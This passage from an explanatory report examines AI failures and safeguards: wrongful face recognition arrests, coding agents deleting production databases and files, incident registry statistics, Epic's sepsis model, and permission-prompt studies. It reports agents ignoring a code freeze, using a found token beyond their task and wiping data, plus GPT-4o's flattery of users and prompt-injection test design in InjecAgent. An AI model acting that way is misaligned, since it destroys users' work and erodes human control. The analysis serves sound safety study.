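| The line-up relied on the search alone | A supervisor must first confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect |
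| The contractor had not seen the thief in person | Only an eyewitness may view a line-up |
| She knew about the match, and the detective was present | An officer who does not know the suspect's identity shows the photographs, and nobody mentions the search |
| The warrant relied on the match and the line-up | Those two are not enough together, and two commanders must approve in writing |

The requirement for other evidence is the most important change, because it would have blocked the warrants for both Williams and Woodruff. The settlement also bars line-ups from including photographs that came from a search, but this does much less by itself, because a different photograph of the same person still shows the lookalike. Bussa had already used Williams's current licence photograph instead of the one that matched.

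There is little evidence yet on whether the rules work. Yu and Wessler list no wrongful arrest in Detroit after Woodruff's, but Detroit had only three known cases in the six years from February 2017, when its log of searches begins, or one every two years. At that rate, there would be about a 40% chance of no new case between the settlement and April 2026 even if the rules had no effect.

The settlement required an audit that could provide better evidence. Detroit had to review every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead from February 2017 to August 2023 and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence, but it did not have to publish the results. The police must also give their civilian oversight board weekly figures on searches and leads, and an annual assessment of how well the technology works. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

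Indiana state law now includes a similar corroboration requirement, according to Yu and Wessler, but most departments still rely on their own policies. Lawsuits may put more pressure on them. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's case against the Florence detective who arrested him. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and denied the detective immunity at this stage. Osorio still has to prove his allegations, including that the detective ignored a department policy to treat matches only as leads.

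## What the failures have in common and what incident records can show

The table compares the cases described so far by how each began, what the system could act on, when a person last could have stopped it, and what was recovered.

| Case | First error | Access the system had | Last chance for a person to stop it | What could be restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grigorev's course platform | The agent swapped in an old state file | His whole cloud setup | His approval of the `destroy` command | All the data, in a day |
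| Replit | The agent ignored a freeze | The live database | Before Lemkin left the project | The database |
| PocketOS | The agent took live storage for test storage | The whole hosting account, through a token it found | Before its single request | The data, after two days, but not the lost Saturday |
| Yue's inbox | The software probably dropped her instruction | Her email | During the deletion, at her Mac mini | Probably all of it |
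| Antigravity | A folder path lost its ending | The whole drive | Before the command, had prompts been on | Little |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Shumer's Mac | A sub-agent deleted the home directory during a cleanup | The whole computer | Partway through the deletion | Unknown |
| Uber in Tempe | The software did not expect Herzberg to cross | The car's controls | Just over a second before impact | Nothing |
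| Cruise's dragging | The software recorded a frontal impact as a side impact | The car's controls | When Cruise designed the pull-over | Nothing |
| Robert Williams's arrest | An examiner picked a lookalike | None, only a list of faces | At his door, ten months after the search | His freedom, but not the 30 hours |

In seven of the nine cases, the system or the person using it mistook one thing for another, such as an old file for the current one, a whole drive for a cache folder, or a stranger for a thief. The action would often have been appropriate if the system or user had been right. Deleting a cache is routine, and pulling over after a minor side impact clears the road. Someone who checks only the type of action will therefore miss many of these errors. The exceptions are the Replit agent and Yue's agent, which both apparently worked on the intended data but lacked permission.

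The coding and email agents could each delete far more than their tasks required, and narrower permissions would have prevented most of the deletions. Excess access doesn't explain the other cases. A self-driving car needs control of its steering and brakes, so its operator can only limit where and how fast it drives. In Detroit, only the police, not the face recognition software, had the power to arrest anyone.

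Speed explains only some of these failures. The PocketOS deletion and the start of the Cruise dragging happened too fast for anyone to intervene, but Detroit police had ten months before they arrested Williams. More time would have helped him only if someone had looked for evidence other than facial resemblance.

Recovery depended on whether somebody kept a copy of the data where the system could not reach it, and harms other than data loss have no such remedy. The people who suffered the worst harm had not chosen to use the system. Herzberg, for example, was a pedestrian crossing a road, while Grigorev and Lemkin had accepted some risk to their own records.

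All nine cases in these comparisons became known because they went badly. An agent that has a powerful token and never misuses it doesn't make the news, so the table cannot show how often broad access leads to harm. Larger collections of incidents have the same limitation, though they are useful in other ways.

### 695 incidents, sorted by what people could do

In November 2026 Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how failures change as agents do more on their own. They started with 3,754 records from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which collects incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the repositories' "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its linked news reports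 and dropped 255 in which the system was not an agent, no failure had occurred, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

The search probably missed about a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two repositories. The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 (8.2%) that belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents, compared with the 695 in the study. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the categories are probably more reliable than the counts.

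Two of the researchers developed the categories by describing what broke down in 200 incidents and grouping the descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes, and one incident can involve several. They also rated the agent's autonomy in each incident as low if a person took part at each step, and high if the agent led while the person only delegated, approved or observed. To check their agreement, they coded 139 incidents separately. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

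The table gives the modes that bear most on irreversible harm. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

| Failure mode | All 695 incidents | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did more than the user had delegated | 261 | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| The user could not easily pause or limit it | 81 | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Nobody had time to step in | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
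| Old permissions spread to new tasks | 44 | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Someone tried to regain control and failed | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could effectively repair the result | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Agents overstepped in the same share of incidents at both levels of autonomy. The biggest difference was in whether anyone had time to react. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of such differences, because the counts reflect which incidents became public. Part of the gap also follows from the definitions, because an incident counts as high autonomy when nobody takes part at each step, and a person who isn't there has little chance to stop anything.

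The 42 incidents without effective repair were not all permanent losses. Some involved false statements about a person that a company would not correct. The study also defines agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants, and a few of its incidents involve attackers. It does not always account for later recoveries. For example, it cites PocketOS's deleted backups as a case where an action destroyed the means of reversing it, but Railway restored the data.

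The study's central claim is that deployment settings shape what people can see, stop and undo. One of its best examples is Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. In December 2025, Kiro was working on a bug with an AWS engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally needed for production changes. It deleted the environment to recreate it, taking an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. With a restricted account of its own, the same model would presumably have had to wait for a second person's approval.

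In one smaller incident, a user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In another, an agent exploring what a booking system could do removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place.

Examples like these make the claim plausible, but they don't test it, because the incidents differ in model, task and settings all at once. Testing it would require running one model on the same task under different settings. OpenAI came closer to this when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated workplace software with and without a confirmation policy.

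### Why a 54% harm share is not a 54% risk

Kumar and colleagues compiled the Agent Incident Registry to compare public failures with the tests that researchers run on agents. They collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a working link and a supporting quotation. They closed the registry to new records on 5 September 2026. As they acknowledge, a quotation shows that someone made a claim but does not confirm every detail of it.

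In 92 of the records, a system failed without any attacker, and in 87 of those someone suffered real harm. That 95% share is high mainly because an agent's harmless mistakes seldom become news. Another 285 records come from people who disclosed a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only five of these involved real harm.

The same effect explains a large difference in the registry's harm rates. Among records in which a generative AI system itself acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those with fully autonomous systems, but in only 8% of those with systems that needed approval. This difference doesn't show that full autonomy is nearly seven times as dangerous. The table shows where the two percentages come from.

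| How the event became public | Harmful records, approval required | Harmful records, fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 1 of 1 | 17 of 17 |
| A failure without an attacker | 1 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
| A disclosed weakness | 0 of 13 | 1 of 20 |
| A research demonstration | 0 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| Total | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Nearly all the approval-gated records are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone. The two events from real use both caused harm. If researchers had never published their 26 disclosures and demonstrations about fully autonomous systems, the share of records for those systems that involve harm would have been 30 of 33, or 91%, even though the systems would have behaved the same way.

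Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources. The adjusted shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Most of the gap disappears, although the approval-gated figure depends heavily on three events from real use.

Even these adjusted shares don't measure risk, which depends on how many times people used the systems, including all the times nothing went wrong. If fully autonomous agents had carried out ten million tasks during the period, the 32 harmful events would amount to about one per 300,000 tasks. If they had carried out only 10,000 tasks, the rate would be about one in 300, but the registry figure would still be 54%.

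The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest. This could have affected which events they looked for and how they labelled them. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so the review was not independent. Still, the researchers repeatedly warn against reading their figures as risks, even though an alarming risk figure would have suited their employer better.

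Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from another company that sells security software, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker involved, about twice the registry's 92. Different rules for which cases to include could easily explain the gap. Neither number is a good measure of how common such damage is.

The registry is more useful for finding what tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case includes an instruction planted by an attacker, so an agent could pass all of them and still make the kind of mistake behind the 92 failures.

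### What the records leave out

Self-driving companies count their miles, so Waymo can publish a crash rate. No coding agent's developer seems to publish an equivalent figure, such as the number of customer sessions alongside the number of deletions customers reported. OpenAI's deployment simulation can produce a rate, but its tasks came from the company's own employees. One of aviation's best-known incident collections has a similar gap. Kumar and colleagues note that reports from NASA's voluntary reporting system cannot be used to estimate how often the reported events happen.

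A developer's personal experience can't show whether one model deletes data more often than others. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, quotes Bruno Lemos's complaint that no other model had ever deleted his production database. If such losses were equally rare with every model, most developers would never see one, and those who did could usually make the same complaint about whichever model they were using at the time.

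Some victims also get more publicity than others. Lemkin runs a large online community, Shumer heads an AI company, and Yue's job title made her deleted email newsworthy. A photographer who wants to remain anonymous is much less likely to make the news. Successful safeguards get even less attention, because a blocked command leaves nothing to report. The registry also reflects researchers' habits. Its largest source is a single independent research site, and excluding that site raises the share of harmful records in the main group of 336 from 24% to 31%.

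The records that do exist often lack the most useful details. For 390 of the registry's 487 events, the sources don't establish how any control performed. Too few mention reversibility for Kumar and colleagues to analyse it, so nobody can use the registry to count irreversible harms.

Summaries can also be misleading about recovery. The AI-generated text in an OECD entry on the earlier deletions, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes "significant data loss" among users globally, though two of the three developers named in the first reports had backups.

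It is sometimes unclear whether an AI system caused the harm. Kumar and colleagues marked its role as debatable in 113 records. Among records in which an agent acted, the share that involved harm ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how one counts the debatable ones.

### The lost season of a Swedish television show

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent deleted the entire second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, which was fully edited and due to premiere in November. Aftonbladet also reported that the project could not be restored and that hundreds of days of work were gone, according to Euronews' *Entire Swedish reality show season lost weeks before premiere* (2026).

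Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that the problem was a failed backup.

TV4's account is somewhat better supported because it came after an investigation. But the broadcaster has an interest in the result and does not appear to have published a server log or a written finding. The evidence therefore does not justify the certainty of Priestley's headline.

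The case belongs in databases of agent failures if Aftonbladet is right, but not if TV4 is. A curator would have included it based on the first day's coverage, but might have left it out after waiting a week. "Human error" doesn't always exclude an agent, since Grigorev made several mistakes before an agent ran his deletion command. TV4 went further and said that no AI was involved.

The dispute over who or what deleted the finished series matters less for preventing another loss, because a working backup would have saved the series either way. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the show again, but they can't recover the lost time, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

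### Deletions after the known cases

Reports of agents deleting data continued through the second half of 2026. The most detailed, from September, is *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). It describes a developer who asked Claude Code to update a duplicate of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not update the duplicate in place, so the agent wrote a new one that would delete the old copy first.

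That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, and the deletion took 103 seconds. The developer attributed 7,332 of the files to the old mirror, which leaves 48,218 from the live project. The deletion also damaged the folder holding the project's version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. The agent's warning to stop and read came after the script had finished.

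Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. So the developer could not simply have switched it on.

Several articles cover the case, but all of them rely on one person's account. Antipov links to a Reddit post that has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* cites TechRadar. Nobody has independently confirmed the number of deleted files.

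In July Antipov had reported a less obvious mistake by Claude Opus 5. A developer had connected the model directly to a personal website's live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The model used `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure and can do so using a disposable "shadow" database that it clears first. The model gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

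The command reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and rebuilt them from an outdated plan that lacked two of the tables. The developer could restore most of the content from backups and other sources. A filter for words like "drop" or "delete" would probably have missed this command, because "diff" usually means a harmless comparison.

In August a user of Google's AI Studio described a similar loss in the forum thread *All Project files Deleted By AI Stuido*. The model output a message that the project's files were missing, then deleted them, and did so again after the user restored an earlier version. Another user in the thread also restored files from checkpoints but said that missing files sometimes reappeared after a page refresh, so some of these deletions may have been display errors.

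By early November, lasertiger had posted the complaint about GPT-6 Sol, which was supposed to restart a server. According to the post, the model destroyed systemd, which starts and manages the other services on a Linux computer, and the containers that ran the user's applications. The user had apparently chosen the medium reasoning setting, so the persistence OpenAI had noticed in GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest settings would not explain this case.

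Borecraft's *Claude nukes a developer’s 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* is an undated link post with little beyond its headline, though the incident would be a remarkable addition to the documented cases.

Deletions recurred with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is unknown whether they became more frequent per session, because the number of sessions may have grown faster than the number of deletions. None of these later reports involves Replit's or Railway's databases, which is consistent with both companies' repairs having worked. But the delay that Railway added to its own service doesn't protect someone whose only copy of their data is on a Windows computer.

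### From small accidents to larger ones

A wiped hobby website is a nuisance for one person. Whether it is also a warning about hospitals, banks or power grids is disputed.

Antipov concludes from the Opus 5 case that an agent will sooner or later run any command available to it, so operators should treat the agent as a system account with potentially destructive powers. Wang and colleagues provide some support for generalising. All 12 of their failure modes occurred at both low and high autonomy, and greater autonomy changed the form of a failure more often than its basic type.

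The best evidence for this view comes from small accidents that exposed a missing safeguard before larger ones happened in the same way. The Railway command that erased PocketOS's volume had erased another customer's production volume eleven days earlier, and Detroit police had wrongly arrested Michael Oliver six months before they wrongly arrested Robert Williams.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, took the opposite view of a much more serious accident, dismissing the San Francisco crash as an "edge case". Kumar and colleagues argue more carefully for restraint, noting that public incidents are a selected sample without a denominator and so cannot be used to estimate how often systems fail or how well controls work.

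The pairs look more persuasive in hindsight than they are. After a large accident, people can easily find a small one that preceded it, but nobody has counted the small accidents that led to nothing. Large organisations also tend to have more backups and reviewers than hobbyists do, which is some reassurance, but Kiro's outage happened at Amazon, which already had a two-person rule.

The accidents are weaker evidence about AI systems that might deliberately work against people. In the published accounts, the agents mostly confused one target with another or carried on without permission, and nothing suggests a wider plan. Judging whether advanced systems will resist human control requires other evidence.

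Most of these objections don't weaken Antipov's advice for ordinary failures, because it doesn't depend on a failure rate. A hospital can find out whether its agent would destroy patient records by mistaking one folder for another, even though it can't learn from 48,218 deleted files how often its own agent will make that mistake. It can check what the agent's account can delete and whether the backups are outside the account's reach. If a single command could erase both the records and the backups, the hospital has good reason to change the setup even if that command is very unlikely.

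## What operators and developers had tested before deployment

A hospital can check in an afternoon which records an AI agent can delete. Testing how well AI software works on the hospital's own patients takes much longer, and many hospitals have not done so for most of the software they use. The developer's figures are a poor substitute if the developer tested under different conditions.

Earlier cases had similar gaps, either in the testing or in the response to its results. Summer Yue tested her email agent for weeks, but on an inbox too small to trigger the fault. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a worrying test result on the model's tendency to destroy users' data.

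### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The software can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, so any weakness in its predictions was not due to a lack of data.

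In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model. It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. On this measure, called the AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

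The table counts hospital stays at an alert threshold of 6. Some of its figures come from subtracting the study's published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of these 843 patients. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 alerted patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

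Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. It would have produced fewer, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between the two results to different definitions of sepsis and its timing, and does not accuse Epic of a faulty calculation. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of each case to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh considered Epic's definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

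The original model also took antibiotics as an input, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient's score then rises and triggers an alert at 12:15. A test that counts this alert as a success credits the software with the doctor's diagnosis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when every score during the stay counted, but did worse on early predictions, which are the ones a doctor needs.

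Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. The results varied greatly between hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Such hospitals could not have relied even on another hospital's independent test.

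These studies show that the model detected sepsis poorly, but they do not trace any individual death to it. Staff also watch for sepsis themselves, so they can catch cases the model misses. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics. The rest might have been treated late without the software too. To show that the software caused a death, an investigator would need evidence that staff had delayed treatment because no alert came.

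### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients to address the variation between sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. They excluded scores from after sepsis began and set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
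|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first showed suspicion. Epic seems to have largely fixed the timing problem, but the right threshold depends on the hospital. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more than the intended 40% of cases.

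The model also needs a blood count to score a patient reliably in the first hour of a stay, so the researchers had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. A hospital that reads only the AUROC would not learn that it leaves these patients out.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that how the model is evaluated matters as much as the choice of hospital. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, using the version without local adjustment. When they took each patient's highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked predictions hour by hour against what happened in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to a nurse's experience,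 because a nurse has to respond when an alert appears, before knowing which score will be the patient's highest.

Hospitals often handle frequent alarms by muting repeats, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alarm could silence a later, useful one. A hospital should therefore test the model with the muting it plans to use. Local adjustment might improve the result, so the simulation isn't a reason to reject muting everywhere.

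Tufts was running the model in "silent mode" at the time, so it scored real patients but staff did not see the scores. This is a good way to test predictions because the patients and records are real and a false alarm does no harm. The four health systems in the larger study could not run both versions silently because their staff already depended on the alerts.

Neither study shows whether the revised model saves lives. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

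### Which hospitals test on their own patients

The best national evidence comes from an American Hospital Association survey in which hospitals say what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of hospitals using such models in 2024 had tested at least a few for accuracy, and 74% had tested at least a few for bias, such as more false alarms for one race than another. The share that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias.

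Few hospitals said they had tested nothing. More said they didn't know, 15% for accuracy and 21% for bias. This is somewhat worrying because the survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology.

The table shows which hospitals lagged in 2024. The figures appear to count those that had tested all or most of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
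|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Using the leading records vendor, Epic | 80% | 64% |
| Using another vendor | 52% | 45% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% |

The share of independent hospitals that evaluated their models for accuracy fell slightly, from 44% in 2023. Money and staff are part of the reason, since University of Minnesota researchers found in the 2023 survey that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models.

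Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely, a problem that money can't easily solve. Suppose a hospital treats 60 sepsis patients in a year and the model detects 36 of them, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 47% to 71%. If ten of those patients are Black and the model detects six, the interval for Black patients runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to show whether the model performs worse for them. A hospital in a larger system can pool its records with others, but an independent one may need years to collect enough cases.

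The survey probably overstates how well hospitals test their models. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, though the researchers weighted the answers to compensate. Hospitals also reported on their own testing, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a silent trial to a short calculation that repeats Epic's original timing error. The survey doesn't cover whether anyone changed or switched off a model because of a bad result.

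*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was writing clinical notes from recordings of appointments. The paper covers adoption, not testing, so the 2024 figures on predictive models remain the better guide to what hospitals check. Notes are also harder to test than predictions, because a hospital can compare a sepsis score with who later developed sepsis, but someone must know what the patient said to find an omission in a note.

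### A warning that OpenAI overruled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company tested the update before release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

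OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It went ahead with the release because the numbers were favourable, despite a vague human objection, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model too agreeable. Its trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of rating, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to get good ratings from them.

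The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even this quick repair could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice over the weekend. OpenAI acknowledged concerns about mental health and risky behaviour, but its account does not connect the update to any particular person's injury or death.

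OpenAI could have responded to the objection with a few days of targeted testing, without letting it decide whether to release the model. A company that stopped for every tester's unease would seldom release anything, but a short delay here would have inconvenienced users little, since they already had a working model.

OpenAI changed its rules afterwards, promising to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was human judgement and the user trial looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an early "alpha" phase for volunteers. Under these rules, the company still decides how bad a result must be to block a release, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol fourteen months later.

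### Why tests built around attackers miss accidents

OpenAI also wrote in its account of the GPT-4o release that the safety tests able to block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while tests of hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. No attacker was involved in the Grigorev, Lemkin, Crane or Yue cases, though the emphasis on malicious users is understandable because an attacker can look for a weakness and use it repeatedly.

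InjecAgent, the set of 1,054 agent tests that Kumar and colleagues compared with their incident registry, shows what such tests leave out. It combines each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacker cases. In each test, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, and the test measures whether the agent obeys it. For example, a user might ask for a summary of product reviews, and one review might contain an instruction to send the user's address to a stranger.

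Kumar and colleagues matched each test to the kind of product it most resembles. They assigned 434 to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents, and none to the registry's other nine settings, which include consumer chatbots and multi-agent systems. Someone else might match the tests differently, but every test would still involve an attacker, while 92 of the registry's records describe cases without one.

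Kumar and colleagues suggest filling this gap by varying the workload, state, permissions and means of recovery. Adding more attacks would not fill it, because an agent can pass an attack test by ignoring the planted text. In an ordinary accident, the agent is trying to do what the user asked but is wrong about the situation. The table applies the four categories to cases described earlier.

| What the tester varies | Example of a test | Similar accident |
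|---|---|---|
| Workload | Sort 5,000 emails instead of 50 | Yue's inbox |
| State | Clean up with an out-of-date list of what exists | Grigorev's course platform |
| Permissions | Fix a staging fault with a powerful token in a nearby file | PocketOS's database |
| Recovery | Delete a volume that also holds its own backups | PocketOS's backups |

An operator can run tests like these on a disposable copy of its own system. The tester has to check everything the agent changed, as well as whether it completed the task. Joey Kudish's agent completed its task correctly before it began deleting his files, so a test that ended at that point would have recorded a success.

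Attack tests are still necessary, and some precautions, such as narrow permissions, limit both attacks and accidents. InjecAgent studies planted instructions by design, so its narrow range is a fault only if someone treats a good score as proof of general safety. Developers can also test for accidents, as OpenAI did with Sol.

### Faults that appear only in wide use

Developers reasonably object to demands for more testing because they can't anticipate every combination of computer, task and user, and some faults are too rare to appear in any affordable test. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI argued that its evaluations would never catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle problems.

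Given this, developers use staged releases to try to limit the damage. They give a new version to a small share of users, watch for trouble, and widen access only if the results are good. For example, suppose file deletions cause one loss in every 100,000 sessions, the invented rate used earlier, and there are two million sessions a day. Suppose also that each stage lasts a week and one victim in ten reports the loss.

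| Share of sessions | Sessions in the week | Expected losses | Chance of at least one loss | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14,000 | 0.14 | 13% | 1% |
| 1% | 140,000 | 1.4 | 75% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.4 million | 14 | Nearly 100% | 75% |
| 100% | 14 million | 140 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The developer would most likely first hear of the fault during the 10% stage, and about 15 people would have lost files by the end of that stage. With an immediate full release, 140 people would lose files in the first week. Staging could therefore prevent most of the losses, but only if the developer recognises the fault from the first report and stops the release. It would not protect the people in the early stages, whose losses would be just as permanent.

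An early stage without losses is weak evidence of safety. If 14,000 sessions pass without a loss, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 4,700 (roughly three divided by the number of sessions). That upper limit is more than 20 times the rate in the example. Cruise's record before the San Francisco crash was weak evidence for the same reason.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Volunteers in an alpha phase are likely to be enthusiasts, who may keep better backups or notice problems sooner than a photographer building his first app. OpenAI said Sol's deletions mostly affected people who turned on full access. With a fault like that, a trial that includes few such users will make the model look safer than it is for them.

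A staged release also depends on measuring the right thing. OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update to a small group first, then released it to everyone over two days. Neither step prevented the problem, because users liked the model and that was what the early results measured.

For a sepsis score, silent mode avoids much of the risk to early users. It works less well for an agent, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. If the software withholds the first command, nobody can observe what the agent would have done next unless the tester simulates the computer's response or lets the agent work on a copy. A staged release of self-driving cars exposes pedestrians who never agreed to take part, so the consent of volunteer passengers isn't enough to justify it.

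## Whether human approval and other guards stop damaging actions

Testing before release always misses some faults, so operators also need guards that work while a system is running. For coding agents, the most familiar guard is the permission prompt. It works only if the person reading it refuses the rare damaging command, but in a large 2026 experiment, most people approved it.

### One dangerous command in a long session

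Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company, through a research vendor, hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

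Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

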